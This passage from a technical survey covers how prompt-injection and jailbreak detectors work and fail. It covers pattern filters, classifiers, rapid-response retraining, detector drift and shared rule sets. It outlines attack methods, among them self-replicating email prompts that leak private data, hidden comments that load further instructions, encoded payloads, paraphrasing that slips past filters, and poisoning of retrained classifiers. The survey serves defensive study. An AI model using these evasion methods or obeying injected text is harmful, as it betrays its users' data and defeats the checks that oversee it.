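| Garak (a scanner's attack prompts) | 3,294 of 5,968 | not tested |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| deepset (mostly paraphrased attacks) | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |

The patterns did well on the Microsoft challenge because most entries openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but were almost useless on the deepset collection. The Garak figure would be higher without its attempts to elicit toxic text. The patterns caught none of these attempts, which Munirathinam considers outside the scope of an input filter.

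Other filters store past attacks. They convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and flag any input whose numbers are close to those of a stored attack. This can catch a reworded copy that a regular expression would miss, and adding one new sample updates the filter immediately. Of the early filters, this type comes closest to a signature generator, but it stores the whole attack without identifying which parts matter. It also can't catch an attack whose meaning is unlike that of any stored attack.

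Small classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 from 2025, learn from labelled attacks and harmless prompts. According to Munirathinam, they handle paraphrases better than patterns do, but they flag many legitimate questions about prompt injection. Their published scores can also overstate how well they work in deployment. One 2026 classifier reached 98.5 percent accuracy on 465 test records, but those records had the same mix of material as its training data, and a deployed filter has to handle text from elsewhere. Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who tailored attacks to eight published defences against indirect injection and bypassed each one more than half the time.

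Greshake and colleagues had foreseen that an instruction-following language model used as the filter might obey the instructions it was supposed to detect. A simpler model is less likely to obey them, but may fail to recognise an encoded attack.

Combining filters helps more against some attacks than others. Munirathinam generated 50 business documents from templates and put paraphrased injections into 30 of them. Hand-written patterns combined with detectors for synonyms and writing style caught 22 of the 30 without a classifier. They caught every attempt to steal data, change the model's role or misuse its tools, but only half of the attempts to override its instructions and one in six of the attempts to extract its hidden instructions.

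### What an injection has to contain

Polygraph could list what an attack on the Apache web server must contain because the server's code required it. The test in which Bing's chatbot asked for the user's name suggests that an injection may need only state a goal. Greshake and colleagues themselves conclude that an attacker can outline a goal and leave the model to work out the details.

Some attacks, though, must include certain content to achieve their purpose. Munirathinam's patterns caught about 99 percent of the benchmark attacks that tried to steal data, because their text contains things like the attacker's web address or an account identifier. The web address seems to play much the same role as the return address in a worm's memory exploit, although this comparison is an inference. The attacker can change the address but can't easily omit it. A web address is weak evidence by itself,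 since ordinary emails are full of them. Some attacks also don't need one, such as the apartment listing in OpenAI's example, which succeeds if the agent recommends the apartment.

Attackers can also keep most of their instructions out of the text the filter checks. In another test by Greshake and colleagues, a short hidden comment made an assistant look up a second page, which contained the real instructions.

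If only the purpose stays constant, a detector could try to recognise it. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents with a narrow job, such as answering questions about recipes. The method records a model's internal activations for pairs of questions, one within the agent's job and one outside it, and about 30 pairs are enough. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that corresponds roughly to "outside the agent's job", and the detector flags any input whose activations lie far enough along it. In the paper's tests, it missed fewer than 1 percent of attacks, although it was built without any attack samples.

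The method requires access to the model's internals and depends on the attacker wanting something outside the agent's job. An email agent's job includes sending emails, so the method would probably miss an injected request to forward the sales figures.

Self-replicating prompts have a more definite requirement, because each one must make a model copy it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tested email assistants built in a laboratory and showed that a message could make a model repeat it in outgoing mail, along with the victim's private data. In a later version of the study, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. The study calls the prompts polymorphic because many different texts would work, so its guardrail compares a model's output with its input instead of looking for particular words. The guardrail caught every worm in the main test and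 flagged 1.5 percent of harmless cases. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models, had found self-replicating injections in simulated environments. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reported that the company had seen no sign of them in real incidents.

### Whether there is a flaw to describe

Brumley and colleagues derived signatures from a program and a condition that marks unsafe behaviour. For a memory flaw, the condition doesn't depend on who sent the input or why, because no input should write outside the memory set aside for it.

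Prompt injection doesn't fit this description well, as the companies concerned have said. Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to Google, which classified them in January 2024 as intended behaviour, although its AI red team later asked for a meeting to discuss fixes. Greshake and colleagues thought it a "grey area" whether their discovery counted as a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could easily steer a model. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

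No source works out what this means for vulnerability-based signatures, but the problem seems to be finding a condition that a machine can check. For an injection, the condition would have to be something like "the model acts on a request that its user did not make and would not want". A machine can't check that by examining the model and the message, because neither contains a full account of what the user wants, so nobody can derive the set of all inputs that meet the condition.

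A developer can write down part of the condition. The recipe agent's instructions define a boundary, and Wang and colleagues' detector in effect checks inputs against it. The boundary is much harder to define for the browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which can click and type just as its user would.

### Who can tell that an attack worked

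TaintCheck could confirm an exploit without human judgement while the exploit was taking over the program. Some prompt injections can be confirmed just as quickly. Munirathinam's tool can watch for calls to decoy tools, whose names suggest administrator access. No legitimate task requires these decoys, so any call to one is evidence of an attack. Honeycomb's decoy computer worked on the same principle in 2003.

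Munirathinam puts the precision of this method at 100 percent based on its design, not on measurement. The tests so far have checked that the software detects calls to the decoys, but not how often working agents make such calls by mistake. An attack that uses only the agent's real tools will never trigger an alert.

Other injections leave no sign that a machine could detect. Greshake and colleagues got Bing's chatbot to give wrong summaries of search results and to stop using *The New York Times* as a source, and the answers looked like any others. They did not measure success rates, partly because success depended on how convincing the chatbot remained over a whole conversation. If an injection makes an agent recommend a worse apartment, the user may never find out, so a signature generator might never receive that attack as a labelled sample.

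Replaying a suspicious message is also less conclusive than it was for worms. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so Cohen and colleagues ran each of their test images ten times and averaged the results. If an injection works one time in five, a single replay will miss it 80 percent of the time, and ten replays will all miss it about 11 percent of the time. A defender who treats failed replays as proof that a message is harmless will put some real attacks in the innocuous pool.

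Attackers face the same uncertainty, but they can practise. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the target model responds, and tries again. An attacker with access to the target model could do the same before planting an injection, and might have several working versions ready by the time a defender collects the first. OpenAI's researchers can also practise in a simulated environment, where they choose the attacker's goal and so know when an attack has reached it.

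### Attacks and harmless text in the same words

The 2008 bounds on a learner's mistakes are more favourable to the learner when harmless traffic contains few of an attack's parts at once. Prompt injections often don't meet that condition, and the subtler ones in Munirathinam's tests looked like legitimate requests.

Harmless text can also resemble attacks. Munirathinam's patterns flagged 56 (32 percent) of the 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a set of requests for testing whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. The patterns look for certain verbs near certain nouns, and ordinary administrative requests contain the same pairs. The synonym detector has a similar weakness. Munirathinam says it could wrongly flag a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

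An article that quotes a prompt injection attack in full is an extreme case, because it contains every fragment of the attack. No rule that checks only for fragments can catch the attack and let the article through. This is an inference from how such rules work and doesn't depend on any particular detector. Articles about worms caused less trouble. People read about Slammer on a web page or in an email, while the worm itself went to a port on a database server, so a filter on that port didn't receive the articles. An agent that browses the web receives the article and the attack in the same way.

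Even the article's correct label is unclear, because the same page could be harmless to one model and an attack on another. A model that doesn't distinguish quotations from instructions might follow the quoted attack, although the writer meant no harm.

### A rule that changes with the model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that a conventional worm exploits a fixed set of vulnerabilities that its author chose in advance. Whether an injection works, by contrast, depends on the model.

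*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test of Cohen and colleagues' worm over 20 successive hops. The prompt kept copying itself and stealing data nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers also change their models to resist known attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injections.

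A new model can also have vulnerabilities that an older one lacked. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had to tell Bing's chatbot to decode their Base64 text, but they expected future models to decode such text unprompted. If they were right, some inputs that did nothing in 2023 would later become attacks with the same wording. Giving an agent a new tool could have the same effect, because a planted request to send an email does little until the agent can send one.

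Wang and colleagues call real attacks "unknown and constantly evolving", so they built their detector without using any real attacks. If every new model or tool can change which texts are dangerous, the mistake bounds of 2008 do not limit a learner's total mistakes. Also, once a model stops responding to an injection, the signature for it no longer protects that model but still flags every harmless page that quotes the attack.

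## 2024 to 2025: learning from a few examples, and how detectors age

If new models and tools keep changing which texts are dangerous, defenders have to keep updating their rules. One study of jailbreaks tested how much a defence can learn from a single example of an attack, and another tested how quickly a detector goes out of date once it stops learning.

### One example, a thousand variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) were pessimistic about fixed defences because attackers had publicly broken some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release, and a decade of similar research on image classifiers had made little progress. The researchers proposed watching for successful jailbreaks and updating the defence after each one, much as the worm signature generators had done.

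Those generators needed anywhere from three to about 100 samples of a worm. Peng and colleagues wanted to manage with one, so they used a language model to produce the rest:

1. The defender observes a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else harmful. It does this about 1,000 times, for a range of harmful requests.
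3. The defender uses the example, its variants and a set of harmless queries to update a defence.

The model expands each example separately, so the defender doesn't have to sort the attacks into families first. That sorting was the slowest step in Polygraph and one of the easiest for attackers to manipulate.

Generated variants might also help with red herrings, the unnecessary features that attackers can plant to mislead a signature generator, because a phrase that happens to be in the one observed example need not appear in all thousand variants. But the procedure never runs the variants against the target to see which ones still work, so the language model's choice of which features to keep is a guess. ShieldGen included such a test for worm exploits in 2007.

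Some of the guessed variants were poor. In one, a request for weapon-making instructions had become a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. When a defence learns from such variants, some of its examples are harmless text labelled as attacks.

The method also depends on noticing when a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that defenders could do this after the model had replied, when they would have time for slower checks. In the experiments, another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

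### Five ways to use the variants

The researchers compared five defences, all of which act on the user's prompt:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, writes regular expressions that match the attacks.
- A guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens prompts, undergoes further training on the attacks and harmless queries.
- A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless queries using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
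- The guard model receives the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt, as examples to compare it with.
- Claude writes a reminder of the target model's principles, which the system adds to the end of prompts that resemble a known attack.

The regular expressions most resemble the signatures of the worm era. Claude tried to write one for every example and every variant. A program then checked that each expression ran quickly, matched its intended attack, and matched nothing in a fixed set of harmless prompts. If an expression failed, the program reported the reason and Claude tried again, up to five times. The finished filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one expression that had passed.

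Even if each rule passes its own check, thousands of them together can block many harmless prompts. A rule that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless prompts has a 94 percent chance of passing a check against 6,000 of them, the number the study used to train its embedding classifier. If 5,000 such rules each flagged different prompts, together they would block 5 percent of harmless traffic. Rules written for similar variants would overlap, so the real figure should be lower, but an operator would need to test the whole collection as well as each rule.

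For the guard model, Peng and colleagues started with Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter classifier from Meta. They trained it for one pass over 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold so that the system refused the same number of training queries as before. Any improvement in its score therefore had to come from telling attacks and harmless prompts apart more accurately, not from blocking more prompts overall.

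### Familiar attacks and altered ones

The tests used six families of jailbreak. In some, an attacking model refined its prompt by trial and error or gradually steered a conversation towards a forbidden topic. Others hid the request in an encoding or in an innocent-looking writing task. To imitate an attacker modifying a known method, the researchers also made an altered variant of each family, for example with a different encoding or kind of writing task. They kept these variants out of the examples the defences learned from. The researchers used each family to attempt 100 harmful requests in its original form and 100 others in its altered form.

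The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers counted how many harmless queries the updated systems refused. The queries came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

With one example from each attack family, the regular expressions cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on altered variants. The guard model, retrained with the same number of examples, cut the success rate more than 240-fold for familiar attacks and more than 15-fold for altered ones.

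The regular expressions probably failed for the same reason that hand-written patterns miss paraphrases. An expression that matches one encoding matches little in another. A model could write the rules more quickly, but they still matched specific wording.

The guard model's success depended heavily on the number of variants. With one example per family and no variants, attacks of both kinds succeeded against it 12 percent of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Variants also helped the regular expressions and the embedding classifier, but only halved the success rates of attacks against them. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped the guard model somewhat and made little difference to the other defences.

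All five defences refused more harmless queries than before, though the increase was smallest for the guard model. That result may make the guard model look better than it is, because its new training data included other WildChat queries, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what WildChat queries look like. An operator could get the same benefit by training on its own traffic, but would have little reason to expect it on other kinds of traffic.

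The researchers chose the altered variants in advance, so these variants are a weaker test than an attacker who studies the updated defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the updates worked might design attacks around them. They also note that rapid response suits threats where each failure does little damage, because every new attack has to succeed at least once before the defence can learn from it.

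### From a benchmark to working safeguards

Six months later, Anthropic included the method in its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under stricter protections against help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the 2024 research as an important reason to believe quick repairs were feasible. The company aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat.

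Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test than the original benchmark. It used about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent.

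This is good evidence that training on variants of past attacks can help detect later attacks written by people. It doesn't show how the retrained classifier would fare against someone trying to beat it, because the testers were attacking an earlier system.

The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology text would probably reduce it.

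Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that worked across its whole list of dangerous topics to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic still had rapid response among its safeguards in February 2026. By then, it had changed its classifiers repeatedly and given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. More than 100 outside testers a month were looking for weaknesses, for rewards of up to $45,000, and the company could train on their attempts. Paying testers gives the defender examples of attacks before criminals use them, if the testers find the same attacks.

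*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that by January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work for a whole range of forbidden questions. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that they did find narrower jailbreaks. That version had other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much rapid response contributed.

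Attackers can deliberately mistrain a detector that learns from their prompts, a risk researchers identified for worms in 2006. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 study, found that poisoning 1 percent of the training data could make a rapidly updated classifier misclassify nearly all of the inputs an attacker targeted, either by flagging harmless ones or by missing attacks.

One company involves people in updating its guard model, partly because of this danger. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guard model sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Some Sangfor staff co-wrote the study. When the guard model misses a new kind of jailbreak or harmful topic, security staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples.

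Half of those samples are harmless. For a new style of jailbreak, the harmless half uses the same style, so the guard model doesn't learn to treat the style itself as an attack. The guard model then trains afresh on the new samples and the data kept from every past update, which lets it learn a new threat without forgetting old ones.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the samples were weak in that language too. It also handles only single exchanges, not attacks spread over a conversation.

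Removing the person who confirms each threat can leave gaps. The guard model in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when a prompt looks unlike anything in its training data, and it usually reached its best performance after two updates steps. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it never reacted, because the wording did not look unusual. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) gathers its examples from newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, typically every week or month, so it can learn only about attacks that are already public.

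### How a fixed detector ages

Detectors become less accurate over time if the attacks or harmless inputs change, a problem known as drift. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023.

For a detector trained on the first month and left unchanged, the share of missed jailbreaks rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the following nine months. That is still a low rate, but it is about 27 times the initial one.

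The dates are partly reconstructed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Each was a template into which the user inserted a harmful request. The researchers had no record of how often people used each template, so they estimated usage from archived votes. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. They then inserted a different harmful request into each one.

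These 3,000 prompts came from only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. The wording of the templates is real, but their rise and fall depends on the assumption that votes reflect use. The other 900 jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites, and the harmless queries again came from WildChat.

Harmless inputs can also drift. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a malware detector on 14 months of data, using the first three for training. The threshold should have flagged 0.1 percent of harmless programs, but in two later months it flagged 0.35 and 0.62 percent. The share of each month's malware that came from families absent from the detector's training data also grew, from 1.3 to 18 percent. The detector caught 70 to 96 percent of this malware, compared with 97 to 99 percent of malware from known families. Monthly retraining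 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. People label only the first month of prompts. After that, the current detector labels each week's new prompts as attacks or harmless. The system treats those labels as correct, adds the prompts to the training data and trains a new detector for the following week.

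Retraining a detector each week on its own labels (self-training) cut the average share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

A detector can learn from its own labels when attacks change gradually. Suppose it scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and labels everything above 0.5 as an attack. Attacks score 0.9 at first, but each month attackers reword them in ways that lower the score by 0.15. Without retraining, the detector scores them 0.75, 0.6 and then 0.45, so it starts to miss them in the third month. If it retrains on its own labels, it labels the first reworded attacks correctly at 0.75 and learns the new wording, which might return their score to 0.9 before the next change.

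This works only if drift is slow. If attackers switched to an attack that scored 0.3, the detector would label it harmless, train on that mistake, and become more confident that the new attack was safe. The 2008 limits on a learner's mistakes don't apply here because they require the learner to eventually receive the correct labels.

The quality of the first detector matters too. When Piet and colleagues gave it one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training could no longer achieve a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at two higher false-positive rates:

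| Retraining on its own labels | Missed at 0.3% false positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 3.7% |

With correct labels, the detector missed no more than 0.4 percent of attacks at any of these intervals. With its own labels, it did worse as the time between retrainings grew, and at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it would have done better without retraining. Piet and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the trend is the same in both columns.

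They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the prompts that the detector was least sure about. With a full month of initial labels, using only the least certain half of the prompts raised the share of attacks missed from 0.2 to 2.2 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, slightly worse than the 2.0 percent missed without any retraining. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to reveal drift, but the detector is also most likely to mislabel them.

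The mix of prompts in the dataset may make self-training look safer than it would be in practice. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would add only about 20 harmless prompts to nearly 3,900 real attacks. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks, and the same detector would label about 1,000 harmless prompts as attacks, so most of its training examples of attacks would be harmless. An operator could label only the highest-scoring prompts as attacks, but that might miss the newest attacks. The study didn't test self-training with attacks this rare.

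### Catching attacks unlike any before

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that looks at what a prompt does to a model. It works in three stages:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's reply, and the monitor continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The monitor combines the surrounding text with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and gives them to a small language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

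The variety of harms matters because a model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one. All ten replies would then contain the same kind of harm, which suggests the surrounding text isn't a general-purpose jailbreak.

The monitor uses the same idea as the network emulator of 2006, which recognised disguised machine code by running it. It needs no labelled attacks for training, and its performance stayed steady over the ten months. It caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The self-trained detector was more accurate on these familiar kinds of attack.

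The monitor did much better on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Of those that produced harmful replies, it caught 51 percent of one kind and 79 percent of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10 and 14 percent. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to find new attacks. Analysts could then examine these attacks and add examples to the detector's training data. They considered the monitor's false-positive rate too high to let it retrain the detector without human supervision.

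### Drift without an opponent

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't tailor their attacks to it. This was true of their data, because the people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past chatbots' safety training, and the detector did not yet exist. The slow drift that made self-training work therefore came from attackers who weren't trying to evade the detector.

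Research on malware suggests that coping with that kind of change doesn't prepare a detector for deliberate evasion. In a three-year evaluation, *REPLICANT* (2026) found the two abilities largely separate. Updating a detector hardened against evasion made it more accurate on new samples but easier to evade, unless the hardening continued alongside the updates. Tests of prompt-injection defences against attackers who study them came later, in 2025 and 2026.

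### What carries over to prompt injection

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Piet and colleagues tested prompt injection. Both groups counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained harmful content. An agent that obeys an injected request to forward sales figures may produce nothing that a moderation tool would flag, so Piet and colleagues' monitor would stop at its first stage. A version for injections would need another way to detect successful attacks.

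They also assumed that a prompt's label never changes and that the model behind the detector stays the same. For injections, the right label can depend on who sent the text and which model reads it. Retraining a detector cannot teach it these differences if it sees only the text.

Nobody can infer from JailbreakChat how fast injections drift, because its users shared and reused templates. The same wording therefore circulated for weeks or months. Someone who plants an injection to steal data has less reason to share it and may write it for a single agent. If many attackers tailor their injections this way, each new one could be the kind of sudden change that self-training can't handle.

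Generating variants might transfer more easily, since a model could rewrite an observed injection with different wording and goals. But the harmless examples in both studies were questions people typed to a chatbot, whereas an injection detector has to read web pages and emails, including articles that quote real attacks. A guard model trained on a thousand variants of an injection could become more likely to block such articles unless its harmless examples included some.

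## 2025 to 2026: rule-making in working defences

Cisco, a networking company that also sells filters for language models, routinely turns newly reported attacks into rules. Six of its employees (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describe the process in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*.

### How Cisco turns a report into a rule

Polygraph and Hamsa started from captured attacks. Cisco's system mostly starts from what other people have written about attacks. Every night, a program collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs, vulnerability listings and threat reports, and analysts can add others by hand. Software then gives each report a priority score from 0 to 5:

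$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3}$$

*T* is the priority Cisco has assigned to the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the affected models, and *S* is the credibility of the source. *E* reflects how easy the attack is to carry out and how suitable it is for a signature or training data. Reports that score above a threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive.

A technique that isn't yet on Cisco's priority list gets the lowest value of *T*. Suppose a credible source (*S* = 5) reports an easy attack (*E* = 4) on a popular model (*M* = 4). The report scores 4.7 if the technique is already a top priority (*T* = 5), but 3 if the technique is new and the lowest value of *T* is 0. The formula can therefore rank a new kind of attack below another example of a familiar one. Cisco also gives preprints a low credibility score, although researchers publish many new attacks as preprints.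 Analysts can correct for both problems by revising the list or adding a report themselves.

For each report in the queue, a language model can draft an analysis of how the attack works, which models it affects and whether a signature would suit it. An analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for rules that already cover the attack.

Software also suggests patterns for signatures, but a person writes the rule. Cisco uses YARA, a language for describing malware patterns that some early prompt injection filters also used, because adding a YARA rule doesn't require retraining a model. Swanda and colleagues think these rules work best against attacks built from a template and expect classifiers to generalise better. The rules provide some protection while Cisco retrains its classifiers.

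To retrain the classifier, Cisco adds the new technique to a program that applies it to a stock of harmful requests. This gives the classifier many examples before the attack becomes common, as did the variants that Peng and colleagues generated from one observed jailbreak.

Before releasing a rule, Cisco scans every prompt in its collection with both the old and the new rule sets and compares the results. It then tests the complete filter and rolls it out to customers gradually. A new classifier takes several days to weeks, because retraining can change how the model classifies prompts unrelated to the new attack. For part of that time, the new version runs alongside the old one without blocking anything. Old versions stay available, so Cisco can switch back immediately.

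Swanda and colleagues write that customer use has validated the system's effectiveness, but they give no detection rate, false-positive rate or response time. Their paper is useful evidence of how a company organises this work, but it doesn't show whether Cisco keeps pace with attackers. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the answer.

### One real alert in eleven

Cisco's caution about flagging harmless prompts makes sense because attacks are usually rare. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs were attacks, a detector with those rates would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in eleven would be an attack.

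Catching the remaining 0.3 percent of attacks would barely change that proportion. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.01 percent, half of the alerts would be real, and at 0.001 percent, ten in eleven would be.

Rates that low are hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* randomly chosen harmless inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a rate is below 0.001 percent therefore takes about 300,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm. The labels also can't be wrong more often than the target false-positive rate, as Swanda and colleagues point out. If 1 percent of the prompts labelled harmless were really attacks, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

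A false alarm does less harm if the detector only selects inputs for a second check. In the example, this slower and more accurate check would examine about 1,100 inputs instead of a million.

### Shared rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format that lets one organisation use rules written by another. Each rule specifies a pattern and where to look for it, such as a user's message or what an agent sends to a tool. A rule must include at least one example that it should match and one that it shouldn't. The project requires at least five of each before it treats a rule as stable.

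The project's documentation, as reproduced in Socket's *agent-threat-rules* listing, describes more than 400 rules in May 2026. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit updated its copy every week. Cisco used the rules to scan skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can install. The documentation also reports how many attacks the rules caught in public test sets:

| Test set | Samples | Attacks caught |
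|---|---|---|
| Garak, jailbreaks collected online | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| Garak, all types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0% |

The project attributes the two zeros to paraphrasing, which its regular expressions can't match. Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security in *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. Those tests show that a rule works on examples its author chose, so they don't reliably predict how many variants the whole rule set will catch.

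Most of the test sets contain only attacks, so they can't produce false positives, and the zero rates that the project lists for them are uninformative. A scan of 96,096 published skills is more useful. The rules flagged 1.35 percent of them, and at least 57.7 percent of the flagged skills turned out to be malware. But malware was common in that collection, where the confirmed cases alone made up about 0.8 percent of all the skills, nearly 80 times the share of attacks in the example of a million inputs. On ordinary web pages or emails, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

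ATR claims on its website that it responds to new attacks in under an hour, with a language model drafting each rule and volunteers reviewing it. The only response it documents in detail was slower. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Four days later, Microsoft's coding agent proposed a software change on the assumption that ATR could already detect attacks on them. ATR released two rules 2 hours and 16 minutes after that, but they matched only two of the four test examples. The flaws were also in ordinary software, where attackers have less freedom than they do in plain language.

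By June 2026, automatic drafting had increased the collection from 462 to 652 rules, according to a copy of ATR's home page. The project tested the rules on about 65,000 harmless samples. The most mature rules flagged 0.24 percent of them, and the full set flagged about 9 percent. In the example of a million inputs, those rates would mean roughly 2,400 and 90,000 false alarms. The project recommends the full set only for advisory alerts. Its figures combine the machine-drafted rules with the others, so they don't show which kind causes more false alarms.

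SYARA (pronounced, and sometimes spelled, "SCIARA") tries to catch the paraphrases that ATR misses. Mohamed Nabeel, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote it as an extension of YARA. As PyPI's *SYARA (Super YARA)* entry explains, a rule can combine four kinds of test:

- a text pattern, as in ordinary YARA;
- a comparison with an example sentence, which matches if the meanings are similar enough;
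- a trained classifier;
- a question to a language model.

SYARA first runs the test that needs the least computation, and runs the others only if the result still depends on them. One example rule flags a web page only if it contains both hidden text and wording that resembles an attack. An article that openly quotes an injection should therefore pass, whereas a rule that checked only the wording would flag it.

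As published, the example would miss almost every web page with hidden text. Its regular expression requires a letter, digit or underscore immediately after the quotation mark that ends the style setting, but a normal page has a space or a bracket there. The mistake is easy to fix, and a single test case would have revealed it.

In the abstract of *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules*, Nabeel claims a detection rate of 98 percent in under a tenth of a second, at a cost of $0.001 per query. The abstract gives no false-positive rate.

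### Letting software write the rules

Yara-Gen closely resembles the worm signature generators. The user supplies attacks and harmless texts, and the program looks for short sequences that distinguish the two and writes those sequences as YARA rules. The *Yara-Gen* entry on PyPI lists no test results, and the maintainers have since archived the project. A nearly identical tool is available on PyPI as *Yaramint*.

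Like Polygraph and Hamsa, Yara-Gen depends on an innocuous pool that is free of attacks. Its documentation uses the deepset collection to show how to prepare harmless text, but that collection contains real injections. Unless the user removes them first, the generator could reject good signatures for matching them.

*GRIDAI* gives better evidence of how well language models can write rules, although it deals with attacks on websites. Li, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that hand-written rules can still arrive late. In 2017, rules against the WannaCry worm became widely available 11 days after the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

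GRIDAI writes rules for Suricata, a program that matches network traffic against signatures. It processes one attack at a time:

1. It runs the existing rules on the new attack. If one of them matches, no new rule is necessary.
2. Otherwise, a language model decides whether the attack is a variant of one that an existing rule covers.
3. For a new kind of attack, a model writes several candidate rules. For a variant, it rewrites the existing rule.
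4. Suricata runs the candidates. A new rule must match the new attack, and a rewritten rule must also match a saved sample of the old one. After a failure, the model sees the errors and tries again.

The researchers built rules from 75 attacks of 43 types, recorded during a cyber defence exercise. They tested the rules on 216 other attacks and more than 18,000 harmless samples from the same exercise. With GPT-4.1 writing the rules, GRIDAI caught 95.4 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Three older methods caught between 3 and 20 percent, but they had no more than four samples of each attack to learn from. Removing parts of GRIDAI showed how much it relied on checking the model's work:

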